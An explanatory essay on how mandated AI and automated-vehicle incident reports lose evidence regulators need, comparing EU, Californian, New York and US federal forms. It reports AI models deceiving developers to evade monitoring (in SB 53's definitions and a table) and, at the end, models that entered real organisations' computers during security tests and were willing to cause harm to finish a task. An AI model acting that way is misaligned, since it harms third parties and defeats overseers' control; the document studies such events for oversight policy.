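# How required AI reports lose the evidence regulators need, and how to design reports that keep it

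## How a report form can lose what a regulator needs to know

Several governments now require companies that develop or sell artificial intelligence to report on it. Depending on the law, a company must notify an authority when its system causes serious harm, describe the risks and safeguards of its models, or publish test results. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose such duties, and US federal agencies collect comparable reports on self-driving cars and medical devices. The authority usually prescribes a reporting format, which sets the fields, categories, thresholds and level of detail. A company can follow the format exactly and still leave officials unable to tell why something went wrong, because the format may have no place for the facts that would explain it.

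In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency, based on notes that a nurse types at the door. One evening the system puts a 58-year-old man in the lowest group. He waits four hours, has a heart attack in the waiting room and survives with permanent damage. Eight days earlier, the supplier had replaced the language model inside the product with a newer one that read only the first 200 words of any note. The nurse had mentioned the man's chest pain in the last line. That week, two other nurses had each noticed an obviously wrong ranking and moved the patient up by hand, but neither had told the supplier. After the heart attack, the supplier restores the old model at this hospital, but thirty-one other hospitals still run the new one.

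A short incident form might turn all this into six entries.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of incident | 14 March |
| Product | Emergency triage assistant |
| Type of harm | Serious harm to a person's health |
| People affected | 1 |
| Likely cause | Incorrect output |
| Corrective action | Yes, software updated |

Every entry is true, but together they omit the 200-word limit, the two earlier near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and the 31 hospitals still at risk. The last entry, "software updated", is also misleading, because an official would naturally take it for the remedy when a software update was the cause.

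### What regulators do with reports

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) concerns the Act's "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. It describes incident reports as an early warning of harmful patterns and a way to hold providers to account. The Commission's accompanying announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), adds the aims of quick action and public trust. These broad aims call for quite different kinds of evidence.

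An official looking for a pattern needs many reports that describe the same things in the same terms. Coded fields, where a company chooses a fixed category or enters a number or date, work well for this. In the hospital case, the useful fields would be the model version and the date of the last change. Three heart attacks in a month on one version would stand out even if nobody yet knew the cause.

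To find the cause of a single event, an investigator instead needs in-depth records: the logs, prompts, outputs, settings and model versions that the company used to write its report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds information about the organisation, namely design changes after release, documented safeguards, and how staff approved a change or raised an alarm. In the hospital's case, the investigator would need to learn who approved the new model and whether anyone tried it on a long note.

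To order a fix, an authority must know where the faulty version still runs and whether the company's remedy addresses the cause. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a notification, but it lets the company file an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority may therefore decide to leave a product on the market based on the incomplete first report.

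Regulators can compare companies only if the companies count the same events and report a denominator, meaning how much their systems were used. Ten incidents in 50 million patient visits and ten in 50,000 are very different safety records. Checking a company's claim is harder still, because an outsider needs material to re-examine. If the supplier reports that its system ranks 97% of test patients correctly, nobody can check that aggregate score without the item-level results, which show what the system did with each patient.

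Regulators and researchers have not settled which of these jobs an incident report should do. Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission's templates with proposals from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission focuses on identifying the product, CSET on technical documentation, and the OECD on the setting in which people used the system. The paper attributes these differences to a lack of consensus about what the reports are for. That seems right, and it means regulators need to choose a report's purpose before they choose its fields.

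### A format as a function, and the two-case test

One can treat a reporting format as a function f that maps each event e to the record f(e) that an honest and careful company would produce. Two events e₁ and e₂ may differ in many ways and still give the same record, f(e₁) = f(e₂). This is often useful, because regulators don't need details such as the colour of the waiting-room chairs.

This becomes a problem when the two events call for different action. Anything an analyst does with the records, such as counting them, sorting them or running them through a language model, is a function g of the record. If f(e₁) = f(e₂), then g(f(e₁)) = g(f(e₂)) for every possible g. The analyst therefore can't tell the two events apart with better software or more records in the same format, only with information from outside the records.

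Anyone can run the two-case test on a draft form by picking two events that call for different action and seeing whether the form would record them differently.

Suppose the form has three yes/no fields:

1. Did a person suffer serious harm?
2. Did the system's output contribute to the harm?
3. Has the provider taken corrective action?

The form fails because it can give the same answers for two incidents that need different responses. For the heart attack described above, the answer to all three questions is yes. Now suppose that at a second hospital, a nurse pasted another patient's notes into the system. The system ranked those notes correctly, but the wrong person was left waiting, and he too had a heart attack. The supplier has since added the patient's name in large type to the screen. The three answers are again yes. In the first case, the authority should have the new model removed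 from 31 hospitals today. In the second, it should leave the model in place and ask whether other hospitals have the redesigned screen.

Three yes/no fields allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different records, so the form can distinguish at most eight kinds of event, and fewer if some combinations never occur. A fourth field doubles the maximum to 16, but it helps only if it separates events the regulator needs to tell apart. "Was the patient over 65?" would not separate the two heart attacks if both men were 58, but "Did the provider change the model in the 30 days before the incident?" would, provided the second hospital had had no recent update. A regulator with only two possible responses could in principle manage with one yes/no field, if that field showed which response was needed.

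A form that fails the test may still be adequate, because an official can telephone the company for missing details. The record then only has to separate the events worth a call from the rest, but the company must still have the answer when the official calls. Passing the test doesn't guarantee useful reports either, because the function f assumes a careful company. Real people fill in the same form differently, and Sidhu and colleagues note that even reasonable parties may classify one incident in different ways. A narrative field, which the company answers in free text, can in principle separate almost any two events, but only if the writer thinks to mention the difference. They also warn that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative reports.

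### Eight ways to lose the evidence

A badly drawn form is only one place where information goes missing between the event and the official's desk.

- The company never reports the event. Two nurses corrected a ranking by hand, nobody came to harm, and the law covers only harm.
- No field exists. The form has nowhere to enter that the supplier changed the model eight days earlier.
- The categories are too coarse. "Incorrect output" covers a faulty model and a nurse's mistake alike.
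- An average hides the cases. A model answers 96% of medical test questions correctly, and every error concerns doses for children.
- A summary drops the reasoning. "Risk acceptable" replaces twelve pages in which two of five reviewers disagreed.
- Someone redacts the text. The public copy has a black bar where the name of the failed safeguard stood.
- Someone deletes the records. The hospital keeps logs for 30 days, and the investigator asks on day 45.
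- Nobody can link the versions. The test report covers "version 4" and the incident report "the March release", and no document shows whether they are the same model.

Some of these losses have already appeared in practice. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in commercial generative-AI cloud services, in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company that relied on its monitors alone would have missed or delayed many of its reports. Sidhu and colleagues also find no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries track theirs routinely. On coarse categories, they observe that a classification by technology drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

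The losses also accumulate. A nurse's complaint becomes a line in the hospital's log, then a box on the supplier's form, then a row in a national database, then part of an annual total. Each record is made only from the one before it, so once two different events are recorded the same way, nobody can tell them apart from any later record.

Only some of these losses can be reversed. Redacted words survive in the full copy, and anyone who holds the item-level results can recompute an average or break it down by age group. Deleted logs cannot be recovered, and an event that nobody wrote down is usually lost too, unless a journalist or an injured person brings it up. This is a reason to worry about what companies must notice and keep before the layout of the form.

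### Why formats are fixed at all

Regulators have sensible reasons for refusing to let companies simply write down everything relevant in their own words.

In *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, California's Office of Emergency Services argues that reporting has to be mandatory and standardized so that reports can be compared. The office accepts that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but says that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Even well-written reports can't be compared if each covers a different subject.

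Providers of high-risk systems also have to report quickly. Article 73 gives them 15 days from learning of a serious incident, which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that leads to one of several listed harms. The limit falls to 10 days after a death, and to two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company with two days has little time to work out what the authority wants to know. The draft form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate boxes for initial, follow-up and final reports, so a company can send a quick first notice without presenting it as complete.

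Reporting also takes time and money. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, describes how companies in the EU already report cybersecurity incidents and data breaches under several overlapping laws, with different authorities and deadlines and with templates that are similar but not identical. One shared form would take less work than six similar ones. Extra fields also take time for companies to fill in and for officials to read.

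A fixed form also gives legal certainty, because a company that has answered every question knows it has done what the law requires. This matters a good deal where companies can be penalized for gaps. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, lets the Commission's AI Office fine companies it supervises if they answer its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

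Lawmakers do not always require a fixed form. The same regulation removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for providers' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The stated benefit is flexibility, since each provider can fit the plan to its own organisation, but the plans will probably be harder to compare.

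These arguments support using common fields, but they don't justify having only a few or making the two heart attacks look alike. Adding a box for the date of the last model change to a fixed form would make reports no slower to compare and only slightly more work to complete.

### The regimes, and when they apply

Most of the examples in the following sections come from six reporting regimes. "Frontier developers" are the companies that train the most capable models. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's label for the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers have extra duties.

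| Regime | Who files | What | With whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems it alone supervises | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model providers | Serious incidents and measures to address them | AI Office and national authorities | Duty from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
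| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents; from large developers, also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, on California's definition | Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| US crash reports for automated vehicles | Vehicle makers and operators | Crashes above set thresholds | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | June 2021 |
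| US medical-device reports | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries; from manufacturers, also malfunctions | Food and Drug Administration | 1984 for manufacturers |

The law behind the first row changed days before it was due to apply. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It kept the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which hold the main rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

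Article 73, the duty to report serious incidents, is in Chapter IX, which covers monitoring after sale. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* stresses that the deferral applies only to Chapter III. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a database that tracks technology regulation, accordingly lists Article 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in most of the regulated products, and treats the Omnibus as having brought that duty forward.

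This looks correct on paper, but it is hard to name a company that the duty now binds. Article 73 applies to "providers of high-risk AI systems", and Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Under the amended Article 111, the Act as a whole applies to high-risk systems already on the market when the Chapter III rules start only if their design changes significantly after that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) adds that one unit lawfully on the market is enough for later units of the same design to be treated the same way. A triage system sold to private hospitals in 2026 and never redesigned could stay outside Article 73 indefinitely. If the system were intended for public authorities, its provider would have to comply by 2 August 2030.

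So the duty is most likely in force but applies to almost nobody until December 2027. That is an inference from the text, and the Commission or a court could read it differently. The Commission's guidance on Article 73 might have settled the question. It was due by 2 August 2025, but *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a summer 2026 review by the Future of Privacy Forum, found that the final version had still not appeared.

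The rules for general-purpose models are further along. The Commission published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that formal enforcement of providers' obligations began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In October, Euronews reported the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. One of the autumn's disputes concerned an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*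 that the Act required a report of that incident but may not require one for the next incident.

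## Deciding which events must be reported and counted

A reporting rule's trigger is the condition that requires a company to report an event. If the trigger is too narrow, regulators never receive warnings such as the two nurses' corrections in the hospital case. If it is too broad, they receive thousands of routine events and may overlook the few serious ones. If the wording is vague, each company decides what to count, and nobody can compare the totals. California's early rules for self-driving cars were both broad and vague.

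### California's disengagement reports

Until this year, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly count of "disengagements" and of the miles their cars had driven in autonomous mode. The department defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately, according to The Robot Report, which quoted the definition in its coverage of the 2018 figures.

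The part about safe operation left much to the company's judgment. Suppose a test driver takes the wheel while approaching a double-parked lorry. The car may have been about to hit the lorry, or the driver may just have been cautious. One company might report both cases and another only the first. Even the department later described its rule more broadly than the text did. In the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, officials wrote that the old rule covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

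Apple's first report shows how much the choice of which events to count mattered. Its cars recorded 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles, against 0.09 for Waymo, according to SiliconANGLE (2019), and one ranking put Apple last of 48 companies. Apple had tried to explain its high number in a December 2018 letter to the DMV, which AppleInsider covered. It called its approach conservative and had begun classifying disengagements differently that July. If Apple counted only "important" disengagements, its cars went 2,005 miles between them instead of 1.1, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). Improvements in the cars can't plausibly explain a difference of more than 1,700 times, so nearly all of it must come from what Apple counted.

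The California DMV had warned that the reports were "not intended to compare one company with another". Journalists ranked the companies anyway.

The count also rewarded companies for not intervening. Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles. The cautious one tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt. They take over 200 times, and 5 of those takeovers prevent a collision. The bolder one tells its drivers to wait until they are sure. They take over only 20 times, but 15 of those takeovers narrowly prevent a collision. The cautious company reports 2 disengagements per 1,000 miles and the bolder one 0.2. The bolder company's reported rate is a tenth of the cautious company's, even though its cars made three times as many dangerous mistakes. The cautious company could lower its rate by telling its drivers to wait longer, but that would make its tests more dangerous.

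A rate per mile can mislead even when two companies count events in the same way, for example if one fleet drives mostly in the city and the other mostly on motorways. Critics cited by The Robot Report wanted the DMV to weight the figures by how difficult the driving was.

| | City miles | City failures | Motorway miles | Motorway failures | Failures per 10,000 miles overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
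| Fleet A | 90,000 | 36 | 10,000 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Fleet B | 10,000 | 6 | 90,000 | 18 | 2.4 |

In the city, Fleet A fails 4 times per 10,000 miles and Fleet B fails 6 times. On motorways, Fleet A fails once over the same distance and Fleet B fails twice. Fleet A is safer on both kinds of road, but its overall failure rate is higher because it does most of its driving in the city, where both fleets fail more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A regulator can avoid it by collecting miles driven separately for each kind of road.

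### What California counts now

The DMV dropped disengagement reports in rules adopted on 28 April 2026 because, in its words, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". In California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department announced new measures to take their place. The details are in the rule itself, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, and in a legislative briefing, California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Manufacturers now report:

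- System failures, when a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably.
- Immobilisations, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it away.
- Hard braking, when a test car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph slows by 3 metres per second or more, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.
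- Miles travelled in autonomous mode, for each vehicle and type of permit.

According to the Assembly's briefing, all of these except hard braking also apply to cars in commercial service, which the old disengagement rule exempted. That exemption had become a large gap in reporting. Companies logged about 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, while Waymo, the only company with a permit for driverless commercial service, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

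Requiring manufacturers to report immobilisations is a clear gain. The DMV had known of them only from social media and news reports, although San Francisco's transport authority complained in 2023 of cars blocking lanes for minutes to hours. A stopped car is also easy to recognise, so manufacturers have little room to interpret what counts.

The braking trigger is just as objective, but it leaves out more. The DMV narrowed it to avoid collecting reports of harmless manoeuvres that might mislead the public, and limited it to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. A car that brakes hard for a child on a 25 mph residential street therefore produces no report. The department also dropped a requirement to describe what caused each braking event, because companies would have had to review the events by hand. They must instead enter the type of object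 the system recognised. A car that brakes for a real pedestrian and one that brakes for a shadow it mistakes for a pedestrian could produce the same record, which fails the two-case test. The DMV can ask the company for more information, but officials will do so only if something in the record prompts them to.

System failures are the weakest of the new measures, because the manufacturer decides what counts as one. Suppose a test car drifts towards a cyclist and the driver grabs the wheel. If engineers find a faulty sensor, the company reports a system failure. If they find that every part worked and the software misjudged the cyclist, they may decide that there was no "malfunction" and report nothing. The definition does include situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", so the DMV could argue that the company should have reported the incident, but only if the DMV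 found out about it.

The rule has some safeguards. A company must report a system failure even if its simulations predict that the car would have avoided a collision. It must also file a nil report for any month without a failure, stating that nothing reportable happened. The department may demand sensor data from the 30 seconds before an event. Officials can also compare the various reports, and a company with many miles, a lot of hard braking and no system failures would warrant a follow-up.

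According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, commenters had asked for this measure to avoid overreporting routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety. Their complaint was fair, but the DMV could instead have addressed it by having companies log every takeover automatically and choose a reason for each from a fixed list. Officials could then filter out the routine takeovers and still check a sample of those marked "precaution".

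### The 2025 changes to US crash reports

A year earlier, the federal government had narrowed its own criteria for which crashes must be reported. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of self-driving cars and of cars with "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises. A crash must be reported only if the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, relaxed these requirements in several ways. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) gives the agency's reasons.

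The first change reduced the reporting of minor crashes. Companies used to report every crash of a self-driving car. Now they must report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag opens or a vehicle needs towing. They must report any other crash only if they reasonably expect it to cause more than $1,000 of property damage, or if the self-driving car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. NHTSA made this change because it wanted to concentrate on safety-critical information.

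The crashes that no longer have to be reported are mainly those in which another car bumps into the self-driving car and does little damage. These crashes can be a sign that the self-driving car brakes when it shouldn't. According to the California State Assembly briefing, 58% of self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. NHTSA investigated the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023 over inappropriate hard braking that had led to several such collisions, and Cruise fixed the fault with a software recall. If the damage in each crash is below the new reporting threshold, NHTSA may not learn of a similar fault until someone gets hurt. NHTSA also can't conclude much from a fall in the number of reports after June 2025, because it could come from safer cars or from the new threshold.

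Driver-assistance crashes that cause only property damage need not be reported unless an airbag deploys. Whether a crash must be reported can therefore depend on whether the company classifies the system as driver assistance or automated driving, and NHTSA acknowledges on its data page that companies have sometimes misclassified their systems.

NHTSA also extended its shortest deadline. Companies used to have one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They now have five days, and a crash involving a vulnerable road user falls into this group on that basis only if that person was struck. The agency found that the one-day limit forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while its own follow-up often began several days later. It added that most companies contact it directly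 after a particularly noteworthy crash. This is a good argument for the companies that do, but when a company doesn't, NHTSA could lose evidence that disappears within days, such as footage from a nearby shop's camera. The agency also can no longer infer from the lack of a report on Tuesday that a company learned of no serious crash on Monday.

The amendment also ended monthly nil reports, so companies file only when they have something to report. This saves them some paperwork, but the agency can no longer tell whether a company that files nothing had no crashes or stopped checking for them. Suppose an order covers 100 companies. Ninety keep proper track of crashes, and 60 of those have none in a given month. The other ten have stopped checking and file nothing. If nil reports were required, only those ten would be missing, and the agency would know which companies to call. Without nil reports,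 the agency hears nothing from 70 companies and cannot tell which ten have stopped checking. A company that had stopped checking could still file a nil report, but it would risk the penalties for untruthful answers.

California, by contrast, introduced nil reports in its 2026 rules and pairs them with monthly mileage, so the DMV can tell a company that drove 200,000 miles without a collision from one that didn't drive at all. The federal order doesn't require fleet mileage, so even a complete count of crashes under it wouldn't give a crash rate.

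Companies must still update their five-day reports, but only when they learn something materially new about nine listed items, such as the damage to the car, the severity of injuries or whether the system was engaged. Previously, any materially new information required an update. NHTSA wanted to keep the items that had most informed its safety reviews. The list omits the version of the driving system and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. A company that later learns something new about either should still correct an outright error. It might also mention the change in the narrative, but it can ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative from the public. If no update arrives, officials can no longer assume that the original entries for these two items still hold.

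Finally, when several companies are involved in one crash, such as the maker of the car and the developer of its software, only one now needs to file a report unless another has materially different information. NHTSA said the duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes confused staff who didn't realise that two reports described the same crash. A shared identifier could have reduced that confusion. Duplicates also make it possible to estimate how many crashes nobody reported, a use the agency didn't discuss.

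Suppose vehicle operators report 80 crashes, software developers report 60, and 48 crashes appear on both lists. The developers have caught 48 of the operators' 80 crashes, or 60%. If they catch 60% of all crashes, then their own 60 reports imply a total of about 100. In general, with n₁ and n₂ reports on the two lists and m crashes on both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

The two lists together contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different crashes, so about eight of the estimated 100 are missing. The estimate assumes that the two groups learn of crashes independently, which is doubtful when they work closely together. NHTSA cannot make this estimate if it receives only one report per crash.

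NHTSA uses the reports mainly to pick out crashes worth investigating, and most of these cuts probably do little to hinder that. They are a much bigger problem for comparing companies or checking that each one reports everything. Most of the 14 public comments the agency considered in 2026 supported extending the order but proposed changes to it. The agency kept the order as it was.

### Which events count for advanced AI

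Crash reports start from a visible event, but laws on advanced AI have to define which events count, and most of their definitions require harm to have occurred. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition does not include near misses.

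California's SB 53 covers the most capable models. Its text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
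4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if the model contributed to it by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

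Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed. New York's RAISE Act originally set its own thresholds, including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, but Sidhu and colleagues found that the final version adopts California's definition. The two states therefore exclude the same near misses. The table applies the definitions to five events in which nobody is harmed.

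| Event | EU serious incident? | California and New York critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse notices that a triage system has ranked a heart patient last and corrects it | No | No |
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights | Only if a listed harm follows | No |
| A model breaks out of a test and into another company's computers, as happened in 2026 | Only if a listed harm follows | Only if it also deceived its developer and showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
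| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitoring during ordinary work | No | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | No | No |

The deception category covers only deception of the developer, so it excludes a model that misleads a customer or an outside tester. The developer also judges whether the behaviour shows "materially increased" risk, much as a carmaker judges whether its system has malfunctioned. Two developers could see the same behaviour and reach opposite conclusions, and only one would report it to the state.

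SB 53 also requires a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This emergency rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a thief steals a model's weights and seems ready to use them in an attack, the rule does not apply until someone has been hurt, unless the event also fits another category of critical safety incident.

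SB 53 also doesn't require nil reports. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of incidents. If the first summary shows none, readers won't know whether nothing happened, developers missed incidents, or developers decided that what they saw didn't qualify.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

The best argument for requiring near-miss reports is that serious harm may be too rare to learn from. Suppose that one near miss in 200 ends in serious harm, independently of the others. The chance that 200 near misses include no serious harm is then (199/200)²⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case a regulator that counts only harm would have no reports. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 casualties, so even one case is far too much harm to wait for. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts cases from anyone, already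 includes "near harm" events, so its volunteers use a broader definition than any of these laws.

There are also serious arguments against requiring companies to report near misses. Automated monitors at AI companies already produce large numbers of alerts, which Sidhu and colleagues describe as a considerable burden because people have to check them. Passing every alert to a regulator would move that burden to an office with fewer staff and less knowledge of the system. Near misses are also hard to define, and the paper lists the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an unsolved problem. A duty to report near misses could also discourage companies from looking for them, since a company with better monitoring would find more and appear less safe. California's disengagement count had this effect. It mixed near misses with routine takeovers, so a cautious company could look worse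 than a less cautious one.

That experience is a stronger argument against vague triggers and public rankings than against near-miss reporting itself. A better trigger would depend on something a log can record, as California's braking threshold does. Deciding whether "someone outside the company copied the model's weights" or "the model entered a computer it had no permission to use" takes much less judgement than deciding whether an event "materially increased catastrophic risk". Companies could report each of these more clearly defined events individually, and send only monthly totals for more common events such as blocked attempts.

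Those totals would need a denominator, such as the number of queries or hours of agent activity, and a rule for what counts as one event. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a fault that recurs should count once or many times. If an update makes a medical chatbot give the same wrong dose to 300 people, the regulator could record one fault or 300 errors. It needs both numbers, because the fault count shows how many problems the company has to fix and the error count shows how many people could have been harmed.

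## Writing the incident form

Once an event meets the trigger, the company has to describe it to the regulator. The EU has written two templates for AI incidents, one of which has about 80 boxes, and California law lists four required items. A company could fill in that whole template, or cover every item on California's list, and the regulator might still not know why something went wrong.

### The EU draft form for high-risk systems

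The European Commission published this form as a draft in September 2025 and had apparently not issued a final version by early December 2026. According to its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, the Commission wants the form to standardise reporting and harmonise the information that companies send to authorities.

In the European Commission's draft form, 47 boxes are for the names and contact details of the provider, its representative, the person submitting the report and the person who first raised the problem. The company must use a single box to explain what went wrong, what the effects were and what probably caused them. Later boxes cover the company's investigation and its conclusions about root causes. The form has no dedicated box for the prompts, the outputs, the logs or the tools that the system could use.

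The fields that identify the system include its catalogue, serial, and lot or batch numbers, and its software and firmware versions. The form also requires a "manufacturer awareness date of reportability", the day the company realised it had to report, although the AI Act calls these companies providers. This wording suggests, but does not prove, that the drafters adapted a form for medical devices.

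Lot numbers are useful for hardware, because an authority can use them to recall every pacemaker from a bad batch. A triage system that its supplier updates over the internet has no lots. The software version number helps only if it changes when the supplier replaces the language model inside the product. If the supplier in the hospital case kept calling its product "version 4", the form would not show that the model had changed. An authority would learn more from the version of the underlying model, the date of its last change and a list of the customers running it.

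The form also has a box for the "estimated number of users affected". In the hospital, the nurse is the user and the patient is not, so a company that read this literally could enter zero for a patient's heart attack.

Other parts of the form are well designed. With each initial or follow-up report, the company gives the expected date of the next one. It can close a case as non-reportable if it explains why, so the authority keeps a record of events that turned out not to qualify. It must also state whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether that assessment is still adequate. The form ends with a note that filing a report is not an admission that the system failed, which may make companies less reluctant to file.

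The two heart attacks from the earlier example would still look much alike on this form, because both would appear as harm to a person's health with a professional operating the system. An attentive company would explain the difference in the free-text box. But an official looking for every incident that followed a recent model change would have to read all the free-text answers, and would miss any incident where the company hadn't mentioned the change.

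### The EU template for general-purpose models

The template for the most capable general-purpose models is more demanding about causes. It follows Measure 9.2 of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that model providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the nine items that a provider must report as far as it knows them:

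1. The start and end dates, or the best approximation.
2. The harm, and the victim or affected group.
3. The chain of events that led to the incident.
4. The model involved.
5. A description of the available material showing the model's involvement.
6. What the provider has done or intends to do in response.
7. What the provider recommends that the authorities do.
8. A root-cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around.
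9. Related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The first seven belong in the initial report, which is due within two to 15 days depending on the harm, or five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If the provider doesn't yet know something, it must record that it doesn't know.

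Two of these items are especially valuable. The root-cause analysis calls for inputs and outputs, which the high-risk form does not mention. The last item covers near misses that would not trigger a report by themselves, such as nurses' complaints to a model's provider about misranked patients.

The fifth item only requires the provider to describe the evidence. An official who reads "we hold complete logs of the session" knows what to request, but can't check anything until the logs arrive.

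act legal points out that one would expect a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, since the rules require all three. Without one, an official who opens a report with no root-cause analysis may not know whether the analysis is late or simply not due yet. The Code also lets providers group similar incidents in one report. This saves work, but incidents that look similar in the first week can turn out to have different causes.

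### California's four items

California's SB 53 requires the state's reporting system to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The list doesn't include the model's name or version, the inputs, the cause or the developer's response. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, links to a secure portal for filing these reports, but its public page doesn't show whether the portal has fields for anything beyond the four items.

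US federal court rules also require a "short and plain statement" in the complaint that opens a lawsuit. The complaint can be brief because the two sides later exchange evidence. SB 53's reporting rules have no such later stage. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but does not have to, even if the first was mistaken.

The short list is partly reasonable, because members of the public use the same reporting system as developers. Someone who has seen a model do something dangerous can give a date and a plain description but can't know which safeguard failed. California could keep the four items for the public and require more from developers.

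### One real case on three forms

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents. In each test, the model was asked to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment had left it connected. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

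In its July account, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models had apparently mistaken the real targets for part of a simulation. By September, it had revised this assessment and found two failings in the models themselves. They tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

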